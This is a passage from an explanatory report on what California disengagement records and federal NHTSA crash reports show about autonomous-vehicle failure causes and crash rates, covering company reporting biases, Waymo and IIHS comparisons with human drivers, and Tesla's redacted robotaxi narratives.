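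The categories differ too much for the table to show a trend. For example, Boggs and colleagues had no category for prediction, so its place at the top of the 2022–2023 list does not show that cars got worse at prediction.

Other researchers have tried to automate the sorting. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, adapted a pre-trained language model to pick out causes and effects in the reports for 2014 to 2020. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used k-means clustering on the 2023 reports. This method turns each description into numbers and groups descriptions with similar numbers. A person then names each group. The method needs no list of causes in advance, but it can group descriptions because the same company wrote them rather than because the same thing went wrong.

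Khan and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Pro, a large language model. For each 2023 report, they showed it the 40 most similar descriptions from 2022 and the categories people had assigned them. The model chose the same category as the human coders for 95% of the reports, but for only 74% of the distinct descriptions. The first figure is higher because a stock sentence can appear in hundreds of reports and is counted each time. A support vector machine, an older kind of text classifier, matched the human coders on only 53% of the reports and 49% of the distinct descriptions.

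Models have improved since then and could probably sort the whole archive at little cost, but they can't recover details that nobody wrote down. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that nobody can identify the underlying cause of a failure from the DMV data, although a company's own logs could reveal it.

### How much one company can change the result

Khan and colleagues counted the causes twice, first weighting every report equally and then weighting every distinct description equally, however many reports used it.

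| Category | 2022, all reports | 2022, distinct descriptions | 2023, all reports | 2023, distinct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 11% | 4% | 6% | 3% |
| Perception | 21% | 19% | 12% | 12% |
| Prediction | 19% | 10% | 30% | 11% |
| Planning | 30% | 29% | 9% | 18% |
| Control | 6% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| System | 11% | 8% | 24% | 18% |
| Outside the ADS | 2% | 18% | 1% | 6% |

In 2023, prediction was the most common cause across all disengagement reports, at 30%, but it accounted for only 11% of distinct descriptions, among which control was the most common. Choosing between the two counts mostly means choosing which company's reports to give more weight.

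Counting every report gives the most weight to Apple, which filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Khan and colleagues attribute 25% of Apple's 2022 reports and 60% of its 2023 reports to prediction. That is about 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction reports from all companies over the two years. Without Apple, prediction would fall from 24% of disengagements with a known cause to about 2%. Prediction was therefore the most common cause of disengagement in California almost entirely because of how Apple filled in its reports, or possibly because of how its cars performed.

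The apparent jump in control problems among distinct descriptions in 2023 disappears once Bosch is removed. Bosch, a German car-parts maker that filed nothing in 2022, supplied 137 of the 304 distinct descriptions in 2023, more than any other company, and most of them concerned control. If "most" means at least 69, the other companies together had no more than about 15 descriptions of control problems among their 167, or 9%, compared with 11% in 2022.

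The mix of companies is always changing, which can change the leading cause of disengagements without any change in the technology. In the year after Khan and colleagues' data ended, 20 companies with testing permits did no testing on public roads, and another nine filed reports and then left the programme, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*.

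Companies also gave very different accounts of what went wrong. In 2023, Apple reported prediction problems most often. Perception problems accounted for 85% of reports from aiMotive, a Hungarian software developer, control problems for 51% of Waymo's, and system problems for 95% of those from Motional, a robotaxi developer. Some of these differences may be real, since the companies built different cars and tested them in different places. But much of the variation probably comes from how the companies worded their reports, because the mix of categories also changed sharply within individual companies.

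At Apple, planning failures fell from 32% of reports to 8% in one year, while prediction failures more than doubled. Across all companies, reports of a failure to yield to another road user fell from 1,003 to 73. The cars may have become better at yielding, but Khan and colleagues noticed that companies had also changed the prompts they gave their drivers between the two years. A car that fails to yield may have mispredicted what the other road user would do, so a new prompt could have moved the same event from planning to prediction.

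### Whether the descriptions still identify the failing functions

Even if the percentages are unreliable, the companies' descriptions of disengagements may still show which functions fail, because the companies knew their own systems and their drivers saw what happened.

Disengagement reports support a modest version of this claim. Khan and colleagues found reports of failures in localization, perception, prediction, planning and control in both years, as one would expect from hazard analysis. Fu and colleagues also classified the errors they saw in more than ten hours of publicly available road-test video, a source that did not depend on the companies' wording. The pattern was similar to the one in the 2021 reports. This check is limited because the same researchers applied the same categories to both sources, and the people who post videos choose what to show.

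Despite their different methods, all four studies also found that hardware, software and system problems accounted for a minority of the disengagements analysed, ranging from 2% to 26%. Most disengagements therefore probably involved no broken part. The range is too wide to give a precise share, and some of these categories include more than breakdowns. Boggs and colleagues, for instance, counted system tuning under hardware and software.

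The descriptions are much less useful for deciding which function failed in a given case, because the driver sees only how the car moves, not where the error began. Even people reading the same text may disagree. Khan and colleagues found that their language models often labeled failures as control or other road users where human coders had chosen planning or prediction. They suggested that the coders may have been inconsistent or that the categories may overlap too much.

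The reports also do not show how often an ADS fails to detect its own mistakes. A person started 75% of the disengagements that Boggs and colleagues analysed, 77% of those in Kohanpour and colleagues' data and 86% of those in Khan and colleagues'. Many of those drivers took over out of caution, and in some cases there may have been no error to detect, so these percentages do not measure how often the ADS missed its own error.

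The repeated sentences also hide whether the same failures recur. This matters for Koopman's question of whether most failures come from a few common kinds of surprise or from a very large number of rare ones. If a company reports a thousand times that its car misjudged another road user's path, the cause may be one recurring fault or a thousand unusual situations that the company's form had only one way to describe. Khan and colleagues could match the 2022 descriptions to only 12 of the 36 pre-crash scenarios that researchers use for human drivers, because few descriptions included what was happening on the road.

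Disengagement reports omit some serious events. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) compared crash records with the disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 and found that some disengagements before a crash appeared in a collision report but not in any disengagement report. It attributed 19 of the disengagements before a crash, or 46%, to precaution by the operator. This is a reason to doubt the common complaint that precautionary takeovers are just noise. Some of those operators may have seen a crash coming and been unable to prevent it, and in other cases the sudden change of control may have contributed to the crash.

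The absence of a cause from the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the cause is rare. Companies mentioned bad weather and emergency vehicles in the reports for 2014 to 2018, but Khan and colleagues found no clear reference to either in the reports for 2022 and 2023, although rain probably still caused problems in those years.

Construction zones are a similar case. Khan and colleagues counted them among causes outside the ADS, a category that also included badly behaved road users and obstacles but made up only about 1% of reports over the two years. A developer who chose tests by these counts would have ranked construction zones near the bottom. In autumn 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from California's freeways after incidents in which they had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction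 zone incidents*.

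## What crash reports show about types of collision

Companies could describe a disengagement in almost any words. They have less freedom in a crash report, because the federal form also has fields for physical facts, such as which parts of the vehicles touched, how fast the car was going and whether an airbag inflated. Analysts can therefore sort crashes by type even when the company says little about the cause.

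*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents the results of a NHTSA team's effort to sort crashes by these two features. It covers 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which the ADS was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The table includes only the 1,437 crashes that involved light vehicles.

| Type of crash | Share | Who hit whom |
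|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% | Another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle in 97% |
| Sideswipe or angled, same direction | 21% | Another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle in 94% |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 20% | Another vehicle reversed into the ADS vehicle in 191 of 201 backing crashes |
| Forward impact | 10% | The ADS vehicle ran into an object, animal, pedestrian or parked vehicle |
| Sideswipe or angled, opposite directions | 6% | No breakdown |
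| Crossing or turning paths | 9% | No breakdown |
| Head-on, or leaving the road | 3% | No breakdown |

In about 60% of the crashes with the automated driving system engaged, the automated car was standing still. In rear-end crashes, the automated car is nearly always the one in front, as Khan and colleagues had expected.

Many of the sideswipes come from running a taxi service. When another vehicle sideswiped a driverless car, the car was stopped in traffic or elsewhere in 43% of cases, stopping for a passenger in 24% and parked in 10%. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, a second NHTSA presentation on the same crashes, quotes two reports in which a rider opened the rear door on the traffic side as a car was passing. These reports support the hazard analysts who included door locks in their lists for driverless taxis. Such crashes count as another vehicle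 striking the driverless car, although the passing driver may have had no chance to avoid the door.

Rear-end crashes made up a larger share of crashes when most cars still had safety drivers. In 2021, 5% of crashes involved a car without one, compared with 89% in the first half of 2025. Wiacek's counts imply that rear-end crashes made up 57% of crashes with a safety driver aboard and the ADS driving, but only 25% of driverless crashes. Stops at the kerb, which expose a robotaxi to reversing cars and passing traffic, probably explain part of the difference. A change in which companies were filing reports may explain more.

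### What driverless cars run into

When someone rear-ends a waiting taxi, the crash is weak evidence about the taxi's software. The 144 forward impacts are more informative, because there was usually no other driver to blame. In ten of them a safety driver had deliberately taken over, and in seven more the ADS was not engaged at impact. For the remaining 127, Espeland gives the percentage for each kind of obstacle, which correspond to these counts:

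| Obstacle | No safety driver | Safety driver aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Debris on the road | 18 | 7 |
| Speed bump or other contact under the car | 14 | 4 |
| Chain, cable or rope | 13 | 2 |
| Automatic gate arm | 11 | 0 |
| Animal | 10 | 3 |
| Pedestrian | 5 | 1 |
| Parked vehicle | 3 | 3 |
| Other objects | 32 | 1 |
| Total | 106 | 21 |

Debris, speed bumps, chains and gate arms account for 56 of the 106 driverless cases. Most of these objects are low or thin, and human drivers hit some of them too, usually without reporting it. But the results aren't always trivial. In one report that Espeland quotes, a piece of debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on.

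The counts don't show which function failed. A car that drives into a chain may not have detected it, or may have detected it and taken it for something harmless. But the counts do show that some unusual obstacles recur. Few developers would have ranked hanging chains among the top road hazards, yet driverless cars hit chains, cables or ropes 13 times in four years. This is some evidence for the version of Koopman's argument in which a limited number of surprises recur, though the 32 "other objects" could include many rare ones.

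The table covers only frontal impacts of this type, so the six pedestrians are not a total for all pedestrian crashes. Espeland also states that the presentation contains no safety claims, which is fair, because it has no mileage data and no data on human drivers for comparison.

### The mix of crashes compared with human drivers

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, added the human drivers. Jang asked whether crashes involving an ADS are of different types from crashes involving human drivers, a question that needs no mileage and can include every company that files. The work began with a great deal of cleaning:

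| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All ADS filings, 2021 to 2026 | 3,773 |
| Keep only the latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Keep only cases coded as ADS "verified engaged" | 3,253 |
| Remove parking lots | 3,031 |
| Keep one record per crash | 2,668 |
| Remove cases whose narrative rules them out | 2,450 |

The narratives ruled out 218 cases, mostly because the ADS had not in fact been driving.

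Jang took data on human drivers from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-recorded crashes. The sample ends in 2024, so Jang could compare only 828 of the 2,450 crashes, of which up to 576 were driverless. Jang also discarded minor crashes, because companies had to report far smaller bumps than human drivers do. One method kept only crashes with at least a suspected minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The other used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge from each narrative whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang claimed a difference only if it held under every version of both methods.

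Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For single-vehicle crashes, the driverless share was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share. If they were 10% of human crashes, for example, they would be between about 2% and 6% of driverless crashes. For turn-across-path crashes, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the range was 0.23 to 0.46.

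The single-vehicle finding is the firmer of the two because Jang could check the model's single-vehicle labels against the coded fields. The model found all 59 single-vehicle crashes that the fields identified, but wrongly added some others. Correcting for this makes the driverless share even smaller. Jang's filter probably excluded most collisions with gate arms and chains as too minor, which would explain the apparent conflict with NHTSA's 10% figure for forward impacts. In these records, driverless cars hit small objects fairly often but seldom run off the road.

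Jang could not check the turn-across-path labels in the same way, because the coded fields don't give the vehicles' headings. Instead, Jang counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn as turn-across-path. Even with this generous count, the driverless share was 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. But the upper limit rose to 1.24 when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which driverless cars operate, and it also rose above 1 in nearly every version that included crashes with unclear vehicle movements. The check therefore can't rule out that turn-across-path crashes make up as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. The finding depends on a language model's reading of the companies' own descriptions.

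By contrast, the earlier *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) found that automated vehicles were 1.98 times as likely as human drivers to have an accident when turning. But 1,001 of the 2,100 automated vehicles had only Level 2 driver assistance, and the study compared the odds of an accident within matched conditions. Jang doesn't try to reconcile the results, and the difference in vehicles alone makes a direct comparison doubtful.

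Shares also don't measure how often cars crash. If other drivers began running into driverless cars twice as often, the share of single-vehicle crashes would fall without the cars getting better at staying on the road.

### Using struck cars to measure exposure

An analyst who wants to know how often driverless cars run into other vehicles would normally divide by miles driven, which most companies don't publish. Quasi-induced exposure is a way round this that road-safety researchers had used for human drivers long before. It works as follows for rear-end crashes:

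1. Separate the vehicles that struck from the vehicles that another vehicle struck.
2. Assume that the struck vehicles are roughly a random sample of traffic. A car waiting at a red light gets hit because it happens to be there, so the number of times a group of cars gets hit indicates how much that group drives.
3. For each group, divide the number of times it struck another vehicle by the number of times another vehicle struck it.
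4. Compare the groups' ratios.

For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1, because a rear-end crash between two of them adds one to both counts. For driverless cars, Jang obtained 0.121, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.23. They rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle rear-ended them. If the assumption in step 2 holds, they run into the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as human drivers do for the same amount of driving.

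The ratio is even lower in NHTSA's unfiltered counts, at 0.02. ADS cars in driverless operation rear-ended another vehicle 6 times and were rear-ended 256 times. Jang's filtering probably accounts for much of the difference, because it leaves out light taps on a waiting car's bumper.

The result varied only between 0.077 and 0.150 when Jang changed the definition of a serious crash. Without Waymo, the result was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45, so the evidence about other companies is weak.

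The weak point is step 2. Suppose that something about the way driverless cars drive makes other people hit them *k* times as often per mile as they hit human-driven cars. The struck cars then overstate how much the fleet drives, and the corrected figure is:

*relative striking rate = 0.121 × k*

If *k* is 2, the figure becomes 0.24. It reaches 1, the human level, only if *k* is more than 8. So the conclusion that driverless cars rarely run into the car ahead would hold even if they behaved fairly badly, though this calculation doesn't show whether they do.

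### Whether being struck clears the car

A car that brakes very sharply or stops somewhere unexpected can contribute to a rear-end crash, although people usually blame the driver behind. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) makes this argument about automated cars, suggesting that the human driver behind may not react in time when one suddenly slows down.

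Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, found that 62% of crashes involving automated cars were rear-end collisions, compared with about 30% for ordinary cars. They thought it more likely that the technology was preventing other types of crash than that it had doubled the risk of rear-end collisions. Either could raise the share, so telling them apart requires the number of rear-end collisions per mile driven.

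Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, used California's crash forms and test mileage from 2014 to early 2020 to calculate that other vehicles hit the automated test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles. Human-driven cars were hit from behind 3.6 times per million miles, based on data from more than 3,500 drivers whose cars carried cameras and sensors, which also captured bumps that nobody reported to the police.

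That is nearly five times the human rate, but the test cars drove mostly in towns. The human rate in business and industrial areas was 7.6, which cuts the difference to a little over two times. Location also seems to matter a lot among the test cars. The rate was 10.4 for Waymo on the suburban streets of Mountain View and 43.6 for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, in downtown San Francisco.

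Goodall doubted that hard braking was the main reason, because the cars were more likely to be hit when stopped than when moving. Later counts support this. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) covers 322 crashes, of which 105 were rear-end crashes with the vehicle in front stopped and 35 with it slowing down. In NHTSA's data, 78% of the driverless cars that another vehicle hit from behind were stopped and only 9% were decelerating. For cars with a safety driver aboard, the figures were 68% and 17%.

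This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a car counts as stopped whether it has been waiting for a minute or stopped abruptly half a second earlier. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives more detail on 14 rear-end crashes. In eight of them, the Waymo car had stopped or was slowing gradually for a traffic light, a sign or the traffic ahead, which rules out abrupt braking. But Waymo wrote those descriptions, and the federal file rarely includes such detail. Its coded data give only a single speed before the crash.

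Jang's data on movement are also ambiguous. Driverless cars that were rear-ended were stationary 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. Jang finds no sign here that odd driving is attracting crashes. But a car hit during a sudden slowdown would often still be moving, so the lower stationary share gives little reassurance.

The more suspicious pattern is in other kinds of crash:

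| Type of crash | Driverless car stationary | Human-driven car stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Straight crossing paths | 20% | 0.4% |
| Turning into another vehicle's path | 42% | 5% |
| Same-direction sideswipe | 65% | 6% |

Driverless cars may be getting hit while stopped in places where human drivers seldom stop. Goodall had suspected that where and when the cars stopped at junctions mattered more than how hard they braked, and these figures are consistent with that. They are also consistent with an explanation more favorable to the cars, in which the car detects an impending collision and stops, but the other driver hits it anyway. Human drivers who reacted too late would still be moving when hit. Without video, nobody can tell how many crashes fit each explanation.

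*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, so the overall effect doesn't appear to be harmful, at least for Waymo's recent fleet. Some individual stops could still cause crashes. Even if *k* were about 4.8, as Goodall's unadjusted figures for the early test cars suggest, Jang's corrected ratio would be 0.58, still well below the human level.

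### How the records mislead

Jang found 791 crashes in which only the ADS vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle needed one. Damage can't explain this difference, since the ADS vehicle is usually the stationary one. Operators often have a car towed because a bump has knocked a sensor out of alignment or because company policy forbids it to continue the trip.

Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash exaggerates how serious the crashes are. When Jang counted all tows, backing crashes appeared to make up a share of serious crashes 10.3 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious backing crashes remained.

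Duplicate reports can also inflate crash counts. General Motors and Cruise both filed reports of Cruise's crashes, and Waymo and its test-driver contractor, Transdev, both filed reports of some of Waymo's. A field in the federal file links reports of the same crash, and Jang found 149 groups of linked reports for Cruise and General Motors and 139 for Waymo and Transdev. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) describes removing duplicates only by report number, which catches repeated versions of one report but not two companies' reports of the same crash.

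Palit and colleagues also combined ADS crashes with Level 2 crashes. Almost half of the crashes in their data happened at 11 to 60 mph, whereas ADS vehicles were usually stopped when they crashed. A pattern in the combined data may therefore describe Tesla owners on motorways better than it describes robotaxis.

Companies record driverless cars differently on the crash report form. In the field for the type of driver or operator, Waymo enters "none" for a car with nobody at the wheel, but Cruise entered "remote". An analyst who selects only "none" gets 456 driverless crashes for 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Including "remote" raises the total to 576, but that code can also mean that a person was steering the car from elsewhere.

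Empty cars distort comparisons of injuries because they leave fewer people to hurt. About 52% of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with nobody inside. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference.

The narratives are the hardest problem to fix because the companies write them. Jang told the language model to identify which vehicle had struck the other from the points of contact alone, ignoring fault. In 26 crashes, the coded contact areas indicated that the ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame their accounts. A sentence such as "the other vehicle made contact with the Waymo vehicle" can mislead both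 people and language models about which vehicle struck the other.

A newer model might do better, and the contact codes may themselves contain errors. But no model can recover what a narrative leaves out. The narratives omitted the airbag deployment in at least 20 of the 112 crashes where the coded fields recorded one, and omitted the police in at least 237 of the 512 where the fields named a police agency. Jang therefore calculated the striking ratio of 0.121 from the coded fields. Using the model's reading would have made driverless cars look even better.

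### Tesla's missing narratives

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. Until May 2026, outsiders could not read the narratives in its crash reports because Tesla marked every one as confidential business information. No other ADS operator did so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gave the total number of crashes. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by that total to get one crash every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's own figure for the average American driver, one minor collision every 229,000 miles. With only the count, readers could not tell how many of the 14 crashes the software had caused, or whether the crashes were serious enough to count as collisions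 in Tesla's figure for human drivers.

In May, Tesla refiled its reports with the narratives restored. Electrek published summaries of all 17 crashes on file by then, which sort roughly as follows:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 |
| The ADS hit a stationary object or parked vehicle | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the car into something | 2 |
| The car touched a kerb after a tyre puncture | 1 |
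| A dog ran into the car's path | 1 |

The bare count was therefore unfair to Tesla in about half of the cases, and it also hid a recognizable weakness. The five objects were a metal chain, a trailer hitch sticking out into the street, an electrical pole, the corner of a kerb and the bed of a parked tow truck. Most are the same sort of low, thin or protruding object that appears in NHTSA's list of forward impacts, although Tesla uses different sensors and software from Waymo. One of the eight crashes in which somebody else hit the Tesla shows that a car that is struck can still be partly at fault. The Tesla had stopped to yield in a slip lane, then crept forward at up to 2 mph while still yielding, and an SUV ran into the back of it, perhaps because the SUV's driver thought the Tesla was going.

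The robotaxi narratives have stayed public since then. The Machine Record's *A tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a page in an online incident registry, summarizes one from September 2026, in which a car carrying two riders drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes were on file by late November, 24 of them without a safety monitor.

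Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the two newest as a scrape against a parked SUV at 0.4 mph and a collision with a dumpster at about 1 mph. Lambert also points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that ended well would not appear in a crash report.

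The coding of these five crashes is more troubling. Tesla listed a remote operator in the driver field for only three of them, so the remote operators' role in the other two became known only when Tesla released the narratives. Motorhead notes that Tesla reported the ADS as "verified engaged" in all five. Anyone relying on that field alone would blame the software for crashes that happened while a person was driving.

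Tesla still redacts the reports on its Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which it files separately from its robotaxi reports. In September, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two crashes in which Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons they stopped. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also described such redactions.

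## Crash severity and crash rates compared with human drivers

Wiacek and Jang mostly sorted crashes by type. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, calculated crash rates per mile for July 2021 to December 2024. They compared only Waymo with human drivers, because no other robotaxi company had published enough mileage data.

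### From 977 incidents to 159

After removing updates and duplicates, the IIHS team had 977 separate incidents from the federal file. They dropped 239 because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or they didn't consider it a crash. They didn't count running over small debris or being struck by a parking gate arm as crashes, so some of the obstacles that driverless cars hit repeatedly hardly appear in this study. Two more incidents had no usable narrative, which left 736.

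Like Jang, the three authors then set aside crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. They read every narrative themselves and ignored the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on the car. Two of the three had to agree on each crash, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged 80 crashes reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable. Counting the possibly reportable crashes as reportable, which makes the companies' record look worse, gave 159 crashes, or 22%.

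These more serious crashes differ from the rest:

| | All 736 crashes | The 159 more serious ones |
|---|---|---|
| ADS vehicle was stopped | 58% | 38% |
| ADS vehicle was travelling at 11 mph or more | 16% | 33% |
| Another vehicle or the ADS vehicle was backing | 13% | 4% |
| T-bone or angled crash | 12% | 28% |
| ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle | 9% | 14% |

The familiar picture of a robotaxi being hit while standing still comes in large part from minor crashes. Only 7% of backing crashes were serious enough to report, compared with 72% of T-bone crashes, in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another. Even in the more serious group, the ADS vehicle seldom struck the other party, and the authors thought it was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 23 of the 159 crashes.

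### About a third of the human rate

Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in 49.96 million driverless miles. In the same urban areas, human drivers had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 221.992 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate.

*Waymo: 64 ÷ 49.96 = 1.28 per million miles*

*Human drivers: 901,525 ÷ 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles*

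*Ratio: 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32*

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.25 to 0.40.

The analysis may have excluded too many crashes as trivial. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. Of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes considered, 308 were excluded, leaving 64, so 139 of the exclusions would have to be wrong for Waymo's advantage to disappear. Excluding the uncertain cases as well would leave only 25 crashes, or 0.12 times the number expected at the human rate. A more difficult problem is that much of the data in this independent analysis came from Waymo, which wrote the crash narratives and supplied the mileage.

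The results vary by city:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix. Los Angeles had the second-most human driving, after Phoenix, and did not have one of the lower human crash rates. Weighting the human rates by how much Waymo drove in each city hardly changes the overall ratio, which becomes 0.33. The Austin figure means very little because it is based on two crashes.

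San Francisco's gap may be smaller partly because of how the human crash rate was measured. In the release notes for its safety data, Waymo (2025) notes that police records in California miss many crashes that only damage property. For crashes with an injury, which people report more reliably, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 0.31 per million miles, 76% below the human rate of 1.27. The human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city.

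Splitting 64 crashes by type leaves small numbers:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| T-bone or angled | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
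| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Any crash with a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |

The high ratio for cyclists is based on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 2.5 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The data are compatible with a Waymo rate anywhere from well under half the human rate to more than three times it. The low ratio for pedestrians is no more certain, since it comes from a single crash.

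Some of the overall gap could also reflect easier streets. Almost half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and nobody had the mileage data to calculate separate rates by speed limit. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Beating that average is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person.

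In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo counts outcomes such as injuries and inflated airbags, which are easier to identify in both its own and human drivers' crash records, so that it doesn't have to judge which crashes a person would report. It also weights human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Over 56.7 million miles, its researchers found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo said the IIHS data validated that analysis, according to Claims Journal's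 *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

Waymo's newest release covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, again without freeways:

| Outcome for anyone in the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
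| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

In the last row, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo counts a crash in that row only after a police report confirms its severity, and marks the severity "unknown" until the report arrives, so Waymo's count could rise.

The size of the injury reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human rate because it assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Location affects the benchmark more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 in the IIHS study. The reporting adjustment explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers on busy central streets rather than drivers across the whole region.

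Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because its cars do spend their time on those streets. But Waymo's September announcement called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Against the overall IIHS injury rate of 1.49, Waymo's rate would still be 55% lower, but its cars would have avoided about 220 injury crashes. Waymo's injury rate is lower with either benchmark, but the number of people spared injury is much less certain.

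The choice of benchmark could matter most for cyclists. Waymo reports 9 injury crashes with cyclists, while its benchmark predicts 65 for human drivers. The IIHS human rate would predict only about 14, even though it includes crashes without injury, and 9 is not clearly fewer than 14. The IIHS rate is probably too low for city centres with many cyclists, so the right figure for human drivers may be between 14 and 65.

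The empty cars that complicated Jang's injury comparison can't explain all of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

### How to get the opposite result

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, has argued from earlier data that robotaxis crashed more often per mile than human drivers. IIHS and Waymo both warn that mismatched comparisons can produce such a result, and readers can estimate the size of the effect from the IIHS figures.

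All 372 driverless Waymo crashes amount to 7.4 per million miles, which is 1.8 times the human rate of police-reported crashes. One problem with this comparison is that the Waymo count includes crashes too minor for anyone to report to the police.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Robotaxi figures count crashed vehicles, because they cover only the company's vehicles and miles. Nationally, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Dividing Waymo's 7.4 by 1.9 gives 3.9, but this mixes the two units.

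So the same cars on the same roads can appear to crash a third as often as people or almost four times as often. The lower figure is a much better estimate for Waymo because it compares like with like, but it doesn't rule out a high rate for other companies or earlier years. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, but the IIHS team had no mileage data to calculate a rate.

### Deaths

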